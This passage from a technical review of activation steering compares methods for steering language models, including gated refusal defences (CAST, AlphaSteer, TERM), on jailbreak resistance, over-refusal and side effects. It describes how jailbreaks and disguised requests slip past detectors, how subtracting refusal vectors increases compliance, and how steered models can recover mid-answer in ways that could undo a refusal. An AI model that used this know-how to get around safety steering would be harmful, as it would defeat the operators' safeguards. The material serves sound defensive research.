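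*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing methods across a range of strengths. It tests 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The methods targeted up to 500 concepts from a list of SAE features, and the side effects included losses in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and truthfulness. Both the intended effect and the side effects generally grew with strength.

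No activation steering method made the model express the concepts more strongly than a prompt written by a language model did without also causing more side effects overall. The most effective method highlighted for the 9B model raised the concept-expression score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures. That average depends on how the researchers combined the measures, and most of the concepts were not safety behaviours. When Yang and colleagues used prompts in languages other than English, steering often still produced the intended concept, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

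## Why one vector helps on some inputs and harms on others

A steering vector that works on average can still push many individual answers the wrong way. Braun measured how often this happens in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set covers one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behaviour, he built a CAA vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. He compared the scores that the model gave to the two possible answers before converting them to probabilities:

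m = score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

Steering backfires on a question if it lowers m. This happened on about a third of all questions, from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable.

Too little data is unlikely to be the cause. For most behaviours, a vector built from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Better prompts didn't help much either. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples, and the vectors from each kind still backfired on 29 to 43% of questions. They tended to succeed on the same behaviours but not on the same questions, so a question on which one vector backfires may respond well to another vector for the same behaviour.

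### Activations outside the usual range

During training, the later layers of a model learn to process the activations that ordinary text produces. A large change can move an activation outside that range, where the layers have not been trained to produce sensible output. This may be why plain removal made an RWKV model write nonsense in the experiment by Marshall and colleagues.

Adding the same vector can also move one input's activation outside the normal range and leave another's inside it. Braun describes positions along the steering direction on a scale where the average activation is −1 for answers without the behaviour and +1 for answers with it. A CAA vector is the difference between those averages, so adding it once moves every activation up by 2. An activation at −1 moves to +1, which is normal for an answer with the behaviour, but one already at +1 moves to +3, which perhaps few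 ordinary inputs reach.

Overshooting explains failures at high strengths better than it explains Braun's results, which come from a strength of 1. If it were the main cause of those results, steering should backfire mostly on questions where the model already leaned towards the behaviour, which would be simple to check.

### Features that share directions

Another explanation is that the vector encodes more than the intended behaviour. If different concepts share directions, as Siu and colleagues suggest, a refusal vector might also encode a topic, a tone or an answer format. Its effect would then depend on how these other features interact with each input.

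In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors contain the SAE features that match their concepts. The test covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature was among a vector's top 20 features in at most 0.4% of cases. Either steering vectors consist mostly of something other than the named concept, or SAE features are the wrong units for describing them.

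Braun looked for mixed content in another way. A CAA vector averages one activation difference per training question, and he used cosine similarity to measure how closely each difference aligns with that average. These invented examples have two questions each:

| Differences | Average | Length of each difference | Cosine with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 3.16 | 0.95 |
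| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 3.16 | 0.32 |

In the second row, most of each difference cancels out, and the average describes neither question well. Across the 36 behaviours, those with more closely aligned differences tended to have larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable, where more of each difference cancelled out.

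A second measure, the discriminability index, compares the gap between the two groups of activations with the spread inside each group. With P₊ and P₋ for the positions of the two groups along the steering direction,

d′ = |mean(P₊) − mean(P₋)| / √[½(var(P₊) + var(P₋))]

A higher d′ means less overlap, and it also predicted more reliable steering.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared several such predictors on 38 sets of multiple-choice questions and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

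SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones)

Its correlation with steerability, the average change in m per unit of steering strength, was 0.76 overall and ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across individual models. Braun's alignment measure correlated with steerability nearly as strongly.

To find out why the ratio works, the researchers created artificial activations from a known behaviour direction plus random amounts of other features. The ratio closely tracked how well the average difference recovered the true direction (a rank correlation of 0.91), but had no relation to how much the features' directions overlapped (−0.01). This is only partial evidence against overlap as the main problem, because the other simulated features varied at random and so tended to cancel out. In real training examples, a feature such as a formal tone may accompany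 the behaviour every time, and averaging would then keep it in the vector.

These measures require only the activations used to build the vector, so an operator could use them to reject an unpromising vector before testing it. They predict average success for a behaviour but don't identify the inputs on which steering will backfire. The evidence also comes from multiple-choice questions. A simpler measure, the size of the activation gap, failed to predict success in tests by Bas and Novak.

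### Inputs that need different strengths

Perhaps the direction is right, but some inputs need stronger steering than others. A fixed strength would then steer some inputs too little and others too much.

Braun argues that this is not the main cause. He reasons that if behaviours were hard to steer because their inputs needed pushes of very different sizes, the lengths of their activation differences should vary more than those of steerable behaviours. Relative to the average length, they varied about equally in both groups. He concludes that inconsistent direction does more harm than inconsistent size.

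However, the length of a difference is an imperfect guide to the size of the push an input needs. It measures the distance between the activations for two prescribed answers, but not how close the model was to switching from one answer to the other. Braun's d′ results are compatible with inputs needing pushes of different sizes, because the activations for unreliable behaviours were widely spread along the steering direction compared with the size of the push.

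ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, describes an experiment in which the strength did depend on the input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had edited the weights of Qwen 3.5 0.8B to improve its mathematics, mainly by reducing repetition loops. Four researchers at UC San Diego showed that the edit was equivalent to steering along a fixed direction v with a changing strength:

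push = (w · a)v

where a stands for the current activations and w for a vector that determines how strongly to push. Training w improved the results further while v stayed the same. A better rule for the strength can therefore help even when the direction does not change, at least in this very small model and for this one problem.

### Sharp and flat directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues proposed in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (October 2026) that a small part of the steering vector causes most of the trouble. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on four tasks: expressing positive sentiment, correcting misconceptions instead of agreeing with them, replying respectfully to provocation, and refusing harmful requests.

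For each task, they chose a target token that often starts the desired answer, such as "I" for "I can't help with that". They then defined a loss that falls as steering makes this token more likely:

L(v) = average over prompts x of −log p(y | x, v)

Here y is the target token and v the steering vector. The steering Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the entries of v:

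Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L / ∂vᵢ∂vⱼ

It describes how the loss curves as the steering vector changes. If g is the slope of the loss and u is a direction of length 1, then moving v a small distance t along u gives

L(v + tu) ≈ L(v) + t(g · u) + ½t²(uᵀHu)

The last term contains the curvature along u. For a step of 0.1, this term adds 0.5 to the loss when the curvature is 100 and 0.0005 when the curvature is 0.1.

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature. Azizi and colleagues call those with the largest curvature (positive or negative) sharp, and those with the smallest flat. In their estimates, the largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. They also show that the main part of H has the form

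α² × average of JᵀCJ

where J describes how the score of each possible next token responds to a small change in the activation, and C depends on the token probabilities. Sharp directions are therefore mostly those that the later layers amplify most. Because J differs between inputs, a push along a sharp direction can have very different effects on different prompts.

Llama's full matrix would have nearly 17 million entries, so the team estimated only its most extreme directions, using 12 prompts. This took about 40 seconds per layer on one GPU. They then subtracted the part of the steering vector that lay along the 15 sharpest directions, e₁ to e₁₅:

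v_clean = v − Σ (eᵢ · v)eᵢ

Suppose a vector is (2, 9) and its first entry lies along a sharp direction. Sharp removal changes the vector to (0, 9), which shortens it only from 9.2 to 9. The removed part makes up a share ε = 4/85, or 4.7%, of the squared length. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is √(1 − ε), or about 0.98 here.

In the real vectors, the sharp part made up 1 to 5% of the squared length, which means it was about 10 to 22% as long as the whole vector.

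### Evidence that the sharp part does harm

Azizi and colleagues first steered with the sharp part alone, in 36 combinations of model, task and layer. They report that this reversed the intended behaviour in every combination, because the model ranked an opposing token above the target on 53 to 100% of inputs.

These rates overstate how often the sharp part reverses inputs. The team scaled it up to the length of the full vector, about 4 to 10 times its length in normal steering. They also counted an input as reversed whenever the opposing token was more likely, even if the unsteered model already preferred it. By this measure, random directions reversed 60 to 86% of inputs in most combinations, and 19 of the 36 rates for sharp directions were 86% or lower.

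The first token can also be a poor predictor of the answer. For refusal in Llama, the reversal rate was 100% at all three layers, which suggests that the model would refuse less. Yet when Azizi and colleagues steered Llama and Qwen with the sharp part on harmless XSTest prompts, the models refused 95 to 97% of them. Subtracting the sharp part from Llama's activations also made it refuse every harmful request, often in a loop. They conclude that sharp directions act as noise, which fits these results better than reversal does. Curvature alone could not explain a consistent reversal, since it is the same for u and −u.

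The tests on written answers are more convincing. The corrected vector beat CAA in all 25 combinations, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal, with 50 answers per combination. This table shows how often the models refused harmful requests, with ranges across different layers.

| Model | Scoring | Unsteered | CAA | Sharp part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mainly keywords | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
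| Llama 3.1 8B | Mainly keywords | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |
| Mistral 7B, layer 12 | GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 68% | 88% |

In Qwen and Llama, a vector meant to strengthen refusal weakened it, but removing the sharp part made the vector strengthen refusal as intended. A corrected vector can outperform CAA without improving on the original model. On sycophancy, CAA made the models less honest, and the correction mainly reduced that damage. In one Llama test, the best version only matched the unsteered model.

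The refusal tests used a strength of 5, which may have been too high for CAA. At that strength and at layer 10, Qwen refused 44% of harmful requests when the team added the vector and 68% when they subtracted it. Both are below the unsteered rate of 78%, so a vector pointing the wrong way would not explain both results. In a separate test at the same layer, subtracting the vector at a strength of 3 lowered refusals from 94% to 24%, as expected if it points towards refusal. If a strength of 5 was too high, sharp removal may help partly by disturbing the model less.

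Another comparison in the same paper supports this reading. With uncorrected CAA, Qwen refused 92% of harmful requests and Llama 86%, and the correction raised each rate by only 8 points. Comparing the corrected vector with uncorrected CAA at its own best strength would show how much the correction adds.

The corrected vector caused less over-refusal than CAA. At a strength of 1, Qwen wrongly refused 16% of harmless XSTest prompts with CAA and 11% with the corrected vector, compared with 4% without steering. At a strength of 2, it fully refused 53% with CAA and 6% with the corrected vector. But the corrected vector is more useful to an attacker who can edit activations. Subtracting it made Qwen at least partly comply with 80% of harmful requests, compared with 68% when subtracting the CAA vector.

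All three models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and each vector came from only 20 pairs of examples. The Hessian describes the loss near a strength of 1, while the main tests on written answers used strengths of 3 and 5. The Hessian also depends on a single target token, and a token such as "I" can begin either "I'd be happy to help" or a refusal. In one check on Llama, using six to eight tokens per side gave noticeably different sharp directions (a cosine of 0.61) but similar results. The number of directions to remove also needs testing. Removing one direction raised Qwen's refusals from 44% to 90%, while removing 25 for sycophancy left Llama less honest than CAA did.

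### When more strength is not more of the same

Operators usually expect that doubling the steering strength will produce more of the same behaviour. This assumes that a concept's strength corresponds to the length of its vector, an idea Chris Olah of Anthropic has called "intensity as scaling".

Hewitt found one direction v and four strengths α₁ to α₄ such that αᵢv steers a model towards task i and not towards the others. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. This shows that later layers can respond to a larger multiple of the same vector with a different behaviour instead of a stronger version of the same one.

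One objection is that Hewitt trained the vector to do this, so it may not resemble the vectors people normally use. He replies that a difference of means is no more natural, since an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is also an odd object. He argues that critics who want to exclude his vector should first define what makes a vector natural. That is a fair challenge, but his result shows only that this can happen, not how often it does.

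Ordinary vectors show milder versions of the problem. The sycophancy vector that Panickssery and colleagues built for Llama 2 13B Chat lowered the sycophancy score whether it was added or subtracted. In tests by Azizi and colleagues, Qwen's refusals also fell in both directions at a strength of 5. The usual measure of steerability fits a straight line to such results, and a straight line can't show a score that falls in both directions.

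### Models that recover while steering continues

Steering can also fail partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them with unrelated SAE features. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying. Then, although steering remained on throughout, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation.

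Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in about half of those, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The recovery rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and in three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. The true rates may be higher, because the judge counted only explicit restarts, not answers that drifted back to the topic. The test included only one large model, so it is unclear whether size, design or training accounts for the difference.

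Reading its own off-topic text can be enough to make the model restart, even if it does not detect the steering. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the opening of an off-topic answer, it tried to correct itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. Continued steering makes the correction harder.

What keeps the answer on topic afterwards is less clear. The team scored text written under steering for relevance in three conditions:

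- With no prepared opening, it scored 8.7.
- After an on-topic opening written without steering, it scored 30.4.
- After the model's own correction, it scored 54.5.

On-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. The team suggests that the wording of the correction or some internal mechanism may explain the rest. Selection could also contribute, because the third score comes from answers in which the model had already recovered.

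Recovery matters for safety because the model cannot distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering. It might resist an operator's safeguard as well as an attacker's tampering with its activations. A model steered to refuse could write "I can't help with that", then "Wait, that's not right", and answer the harmful request. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering for safety and leave the question open. Recovery from a refusal might be rarer than recovery from a digression about body positions, because a refusal looks less like a mistake.

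However, users could make recovery more common through their prompts. An instruction to stop and return to the topic after any digression raised Llama 3.3 70B's recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate only to 2.8%. Tests of steered refusals should therefore include prompts that encourage the model to correct itself.

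## Steering only some requests or some tokens

Most of the requests a model receives need no extra push towards refusal, and conditional steering tries to leave those alone. It has two parts: a detector, which decides whether to steer, and an intervention, such as adding a refusal vector. If g(x) is 1 when the detector flags request x and 0 when it doesn't, the edit is

h′ = h + g(x)αv

When the detector does not trigger, the user gets the unsteered model's output, so the benefit of steering selectively depends on how often the detector is wrong.

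### How detector errors limit the result

Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the detector flags, and m the miss rate, the share of harmful requests that it fails to flag. If the detector's errors are unrelated to what the model would do anyway, then

harmless requests refused = (1 − f) × unsteered rate + f × steered rate

harmful requests refused = m × unsteered rate + (1 − m) × steered rate

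This example uses the WildGuard refusal rates that O'Brien and colleagues measured for Phi-3 Mini with the refusal feature clamped to 12, and adds a hypothetical detector with f = 5% and m = 10%.

| Phi-3 Mini | Harmless refused | Harmful refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.0% | 58.3% |
| Steering every request | 68.4% | 96.0% |
| Steering flagged requests | 9.1% | 92.2% |
| Refusing every flagged request | 10.7% | 95.8% |

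The last row shows the limits. However strong the steering, the model can't refuse more than 95.8% of harmful requests, because the detector misses the rest and steering never applies to them. Steering strong enough to reach 95.8% also makes the model refuse at least 5% of harmless requests, even if the unsteered model refuses none.

The real limits may be worse, because a well-disguised request is likely to get past both the detector and the model. If the model answered every request that the detector missed, the ceiling would drop to 90%. False positives also cluster on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as in Canesse and colleagues' conditional test, so a false-positive rate measured on exam questions is a poor estimate of the rate on those requests.

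In a service where 20 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, the hypothetical detector would flag 18 harmful requests and 49 harmless ones. Steering only those requests would add about 7 refusals of harmful requests and 31 of harmless ones, or between four and five extra refusals of harmless requests for each extra refusal of a harmful one. Steering Phi-3 Mini on every request raises that ratio to 81 to one.

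An operator with such a detector could instead send a fixed refusal to every flagged request, without steering. That would add 7.5 refusals of harmful requests and 46 of harmless ones. With steering, the model would refuse about 15 fewer harmless requests, but it would answer them at that clamp, where it gets most arithmetic problems wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues tried conditional steering with the WildGuard classifier as the detector, clamping only when it labelled a prompt unsafe. The classifier is a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, about twice the size of Phi-3 Mini, so it needs more memory than the model it protects. It also comes from the team that built the WildGuard benchmark, so it probably makes fewer mistakes on that benchmark than on other requests.

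### Detectors that read the model's own activations

CAST (Conditional Activation Steering), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't need the second model. It computes a condition vector from example prompts and measures the cosine similarity between that vector and a new prompt's activation. If the similarity falls on the harmful side of a threshold, CAST adds a refusal vector. A grid search over example prompts sets the threshold.

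Two later papers tested CAST and found opposite failures. In *AlphaSteer*, CAST's detector triggered steering too often. With CAST, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B each got no correct answers on 100 questions from GSM8K and 100 from MATH, a set of competition problems. *AlphaSteer* traced Llama's failure to the condition values, which for most maths problems lay in the region that triggers steering.

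Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, tested CAST against seven jailbreak attacks and found that it hardly helped in two of three models. The table also includes AdaSteer (2025), which replaces CAST's on-off switch with a steering strength that depends on where each input's activation lies along directions for refusal and harmfulness. "Harmless refused" is the average over XSTest's safe prompts and OKTest.

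| Model and method | Jailbreaks resisted | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 38.1% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CAST | 63.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdaSteer | 91.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unsteered | 41.4% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST | 42.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AdaSteer | 91.7% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, unsteered | 30.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, CAST | 34.1% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AdaSteer | 85.9% | 7.2% |

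AdaSteer did far better against the attacks and reduced over-refusal in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen it raised refusals on OKTest from 6% to 13%.

Both papers propose rival methods, so there was little incentive to find CAST's best settings. Their attack rates also can't be compared, because AIM, a role-play attack used in both, failed against unsteered Qwen 25% of the time in one paper and 92% in the other.

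SafeSwitch (2025) also intervenes only on some requests, but it replaces the model's output layer instead of steering its activations. When a small probe detects signs of harm in the model's internal states, the system swaps in a separately trained layer that gives more cautious replies.

### AlphaSteer's learned map

AlphaSteer has no explicit switch. It calculates a steering vector from each activation by multiplying it by a matrix Δ:

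h′ = h + λΔh

where λ is the steering strength. The aim is for Δh to be zero when the prompt is harmless and equal to the refusal vector r when it is harmful.

The first condition uses a null space, which here means the set of vectors that give zero when multiplied by every harmless activation. Suppose activations have three numbers and the harmless examples are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). A row (x, y, z) of Δ gives zero on both only if

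2x + y = 0 and x + 3y = 0

The solutions are x = y = 0 with z free. Every row of Δ therefore has the form (0, 0, z), so the map's output depends only on the third number, which is zero in every harmless example.

Now suppose a harmful example has the activation (2, 1, 4) and the refusal vector is (4, 0, 0). The rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0) satisfy both conditions. They copy the third number of the activation into the first number of the steering vector. If the model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 3.5, then with λ = 1 the results are:

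| Request | h | Δh | h′ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless example | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | Answers |
| Harmful example | (2, 1, 4) | (4, 0, 0) | (6, 1, 4) | Refuses |
| Disguised harmful request | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 1) | Answers |
| Unfamiliar harmless request | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 3) | Refuses |

AlphaSteer has no threshold, but the size of Δh works as a detector, and the last two rows show that it can produce both misses and false positives.

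For real models, the researchers collected the last-token activations of about 14,000 harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b. The prompts came mostly from Alpaca, with smaller shares from MATH and from Coconot, a dataset about when models should decline. A set of activations this large will usually span all of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and leave no exact null space. The researchers therefore found the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how large the harmless activations are along them, and treated the lowest-ranked 60% as the null space. A matrix P projects activations onto those directions.

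They then set Δ = WP and chose W to minimise

‖WPH_m − R‖² + c‖WP‖²

Here H_m holds the activations of 2,000 harmful prompts, every column of R is the refusal vector, and the second term penalizes large entries. The solution has a closed form, so fitting takes about 90 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning the same model to refuse, using the same amount of data, took 20 minutes and gave weaker protection.

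The researchers tested the method with seven kinds of jailbreak kept out of the training data, each applied to 100 harmful questions. The table's jailbreak column averages the seven individual rates, because the paper's own averages don't always match them. The AlpacaEval column shows how often a judge preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one on general instructions, so 50% means no difference.

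| Model and method | Jailbreaks resisted | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 49.4% | 92.4% | 50.0% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed refusal vector | 100% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer | 92.7% | 91.2% | 48.1% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unsteered | 20.6% | 97.2% | 50.0% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fixed refusal vector | 100% | 71.6% | 4.5% | 1% |
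| Qwen 2.5 7B, AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 48.1% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, unsteered | 24.7% | 82.0% | 50.0% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fixed refusal vector | 99.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlphaSteer | 98.1% | 79.2% | 48.5% | 79% |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the fixed vector's protection with a small fraction of its side effects. Surgical removes a false-refusal component from the vector but still steers every input. In Llama, it came closer to AlphaSteer on safety (82.9%) than on over-refusal, where the model answered only 62% of the safe XSTest prompts.

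Two of the measures are lenient. The judge had to label each reply to a jailbreak as a rejection or a successful attack, with no label for nonsense. With the fixed vector, Llama answered one encoded request with encoded gibberish, so some of the replies counted in that 100% may be broken text. XSTest's scoring also counts confused replies as answers, which helps explain how Qwen could answer 71.6% of the safe prompts with the fixed vector but solve only one maths problem in 100.

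The share of directions treated as null space controls a trade-off much like a detector's threshold does. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share treated as null space | Jailbreaks resisted | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.9% | 92.8% | 81% |
| 30% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 80% |
| 60% | 92.7% | 91.2% | 84% |
| 90% | 97.9% | 88.4% | 78% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 78.0% | 33% |

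A larger share makes the map respond to more of each activation, including parts that are active on harmless prompts. Results were good for shares from 30% to 60%, so the share doesn't need careful tuning in this model.

### Harmless inputs unlike the examples

The constraint protects a new harmless prompt only as far as its activation b lies in the directions that the harmless examples use. The researchers measured this with a coverage score:

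coverage = ‖Qb‖² / ‖b‖²

where Q projects b onto the most-used directions. A score of 1 means that the examples cover the activation completely.

To test the map on an unfamiliar subject, they removed all the maths from the harmless examples and fitted it again. Average coverage of maths prompts fell from 0.97 to 0.92. On 100 GSM8K questions, accuracy stayed at 84% in Llama but fell from 95% to 91% in Qwen and from 79% to 78% in Gemma.

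That is encouraging, especially next to CAST's zeros, but the test is an easy one. Even a coverage of 0.92 leaves a remainder about 28% as long as the activation (√0.08), though it does harm only if the map happens to turn it into a push towards refusal. Maths problems are also short requests in English, like most of the examples that were left. Long documents, other languages and multi-turn conversations could differ much more from those examples.

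Cutting the number of harmless examples did more damage. With 3,000 instead of 14,000, Llama's average score on the four tests of usefulness (XSTest, AlpacaEval, MATH and GSM8K) fell from 67.3 to 52.9. With 1,000, the model resisted 99.7% of jailbreaks, more than with the full set, because the map had become closer to a refusal vector applied to every request. An operator who compared the three maps only on attack results would choose this one, even though it is the worst of the three.

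The researchers also replaced the linear regression with a small neural network. Llama then resisted about as many jailbreaks as before but answered only 63.6% of the safe XSTest prompts. The researchers suspect that the network overfit.

### Choosing which tokens to steer

A gate can also choose which tokens to steer within a single answer. Steering only the early tokens reduces collapse, so some tokens may need steering more than others. *Right Token, Right Time* compares rules for choosing tokens while keeping the share of steered tokens, the vector and the strength fixed.

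The steering vector is the sum of the directions of ten sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, the ones whose average activity differed most between texts with the target behaviour and neutral texts. One rule for choosing which tokens to steer, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how far each token's activation already lies in the desired direction and steers the token only if that value is below a threshold.

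The other rule, CLABS, also remembers recent tokens. Let eₜ be the gap between the desired alignment and the actual alignment at token t. CLABS keeps a running average of the gap,

ēₜ = 0.8ēₜ₋₁ + 0.2eₜ

and steers the token with probability

pₜ = p₀ + 1.0eₜ + 0.2ēₜ

limited to between 0 and 1. The constant p₀ sets the overall share of steered tokens. A long drift away from the target therefore attracts more steering than a brief dip, but only slightly, because the current token has five times the weight of the average.

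The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, steered away from toxicity, on 200 general instructions. GPT-5 mini compared each steered answer with the unsteered model's answer to the same instruction.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | rep-3 | Steered answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 0.01 | – |
| Half, at random | 27.8 | 0.04 | 50.6% |
| Half, CFP | 22.8 | 0.02 | 57.0% |
| Half, CLABS | 22.3 | 0.01 | 56.3% |
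| 80%, at random | 35.8 | 0.08 | 45.2% |
| 80%, CFP | 25.7 | 0.03 | 53.0% |
| 80%, CLABS | 24.6 | 0.02 | 52.1% |
| All | 36.9 | 0.08 | 43.1% |

The higher figures for full steering, such as a rep-3 of 0.12, come from steering Gemma 2 2B towards fear.

Steering did little harm when applied to the 80% of tokens selected by CLABS. Steering a random 80% did almost as much harm as steering every token. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from steering tokens that were already on target, which fits the idea that steering does harm when it moves activations beyond their usual range.

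The gates also kept most of the intended effect. When the target was an emotion, CLABS achieved 89 to 92% of the full change while steering about half the tokens. When the smallest shares of tokens were steered, CFP and CLABS changed behaviour two to three times as much as random selection. CLABS's memory added little to the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, with half the tokens steered, the full version reduced the toxicity score by 0.24, the version without memory by 0.21 and random selection by 0.12.

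Gating can't fix a steering target that conflicts with the task. In tests that steered Gemma towards fear, the judge usually preferred the unsteered answer even when CFP chose only half the tokens to steer, though less often than when every token was steered.

It is too early to say how well this would work for refusal. The tests used base models, which have no safety training. Every run also used a repetition penalty, so repetition might be worse without one. Refusal also depends heavily on the first few tokens. CFP could suit it well, because a model about to write "Sure" would be far from the target, while one that had already written "I cannot" would need no further steering. But a rule that left the opening tokens unsteered could fail to produce a refusal.

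### Attention as the signal

TERM adjusts its intervention at every token too, but it uses neither a refusal vector nor a harm detector. It monitors how widely the model spreads its attention. If an attention head divides its attention over K earlier tokens with weights p₁ to p_K, the normalised entropy is

H = −(1/log K) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

This measure is 0 when one token gets all the attention and 1 when every token gets an equal share. TERM averages it over the heads in one layer and compares the average for recent tokens with a baseline from the end of the prompt. A signal C, between 0 and 1, rises when attention stays more spread out than the baseline.

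TERM multiplies the update that this layer adds to the residual stream by

ω = max(−1, 1 − βC)

where β sets the sensitivity. With β = 2, a signal of 0.25 would halve the layer's update, 0.5 would cancel it, and 1 would reverse it.

In tests by Dang and colleagues, TERM raised the share of jailbreaks resisted to 97.0% in Llama 3.1 8B, 98.4% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 89.3% in Gemma 2 9B. Refusals of harmless prompts fell to 1.4%, 0.6% and 6.8%, respectively. All six figures are better than AdaSteer's. Answers to general instructions were about as good as the unsteered models', and Llama ran at 94.3% of its unsteered speed.

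It is much less clear why this works than why a refusal vector does. When the researchers stopped ω from going below zero, Llama resisted only 41.7% of jailbreaks, close to the 38.1% it resisted without any defence. The protection therefore depends on reversing a layer's contribution, not just weakening it. Without the baseline from the prompt, Llama refused 77.8% of harmless prompts.

The evidence that attention entropy tracks harm is also weak. In the best layers, attention entropy separated harmful requests almost perfectly from GSM8K prompts, but those are grade-school math problems, which many signals could easily distinguish from harmful requests. The low refusal rates on XSTest and OKTest are better evidence that TERM spares borderline requests.

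Its benefits varied widely in other models. Resistance to jailbreaks rose from 44.6% to 87.0% in Qwen3 1.7B but only from 66.7% to 68.4% in Qwen3 8B. In Qwen3 14B it rose from 72.7% to 79.1%, but refusals of harmless prompts also rose from 2.9% to 7.4%.

### Flagged requests and attacks on the detector

Gating largely prevents harm to the inputs it leaves unsteered. The clearest evidence is that AlphaSteer's GSM8K scores are within three points of the unsteered models'. But gating doesn't improve the effect of steering when it is applied. The Llama agent that Luo and colleagues steered often collapsed, even though its detector was almost always right.

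False alarms expose users with harmless requests to the same damage. In one example from *AlphaSteer*, a user asks for the rules of kickball so that their sister and her friends can't take advantage. With CAST, Qwen 2.5 7B replied with a muddled discussion of the phrase "take advantage". Even when a request is correctly flagged, the model may refuse unhelpfully, and only a better intervention, such as ALTSTEER's, could change that.

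The detector also gives attackers a new target. In the three-number example, a harmful request whose third number is near zero escapes AlphaSteer's push. The researchers tested a version of this threat by running GCG for 200 steps with full access to the steered Llama model. The model resisted 95.5% of these attacks with AlphaSteer, 79.5% with the fixed vector and 57.5% without steering. This is good evidence of robustness to one attack with a limited budget. GCG searches for a prompt that elicits a compliant opening, and an attack designed to shrink Δh might do better.

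Disguised requests that nobody had optimised against AlphaSteer came closer to beating it. FlipAttack hides a request by reversing its letters or words, and unsteered Llama resisted no attempts from three FlipAttack variants. At the default strength of λ = 0.5, AlphaSteer stopped 84 to 100% of these attempts, but at 0.4 it stopped only 0 to 15%. AlphaSteer's map probably produced much weaker steering for these prompts than for plain ones, so the outcome depended on a small difference in λ. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks on TERM to future work.

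If a gate can only turn steering on or off, an attack that gets past it leaves the model completely unsteered. The only protection left is the unsteered model's own refusals.

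## Changing the vector or limiting how far it moves activations

Gating exempts some inputs from steering but still steers the rest at full strength. Other methods change the steering itself, either by moving an activation only as far as a set value or by looking for an edit that disrupts less of the model's existing behavior.

### Stopping at a target

Suppose a steering direction tracks honesty. Honest answers have an average projection of 4 onto it, and a classifier labels anything below 1 as dishonest. One input starts at −2 and another at 3. Adding 6 to both brings the dishonest input up to the honest average but pushes the honest one to 9, well past it. Ordinary clamping to 4 would also move both inputs, while an edit applied only to inputs labeled dishonest moves the first to 4 and leaves the second at 3.

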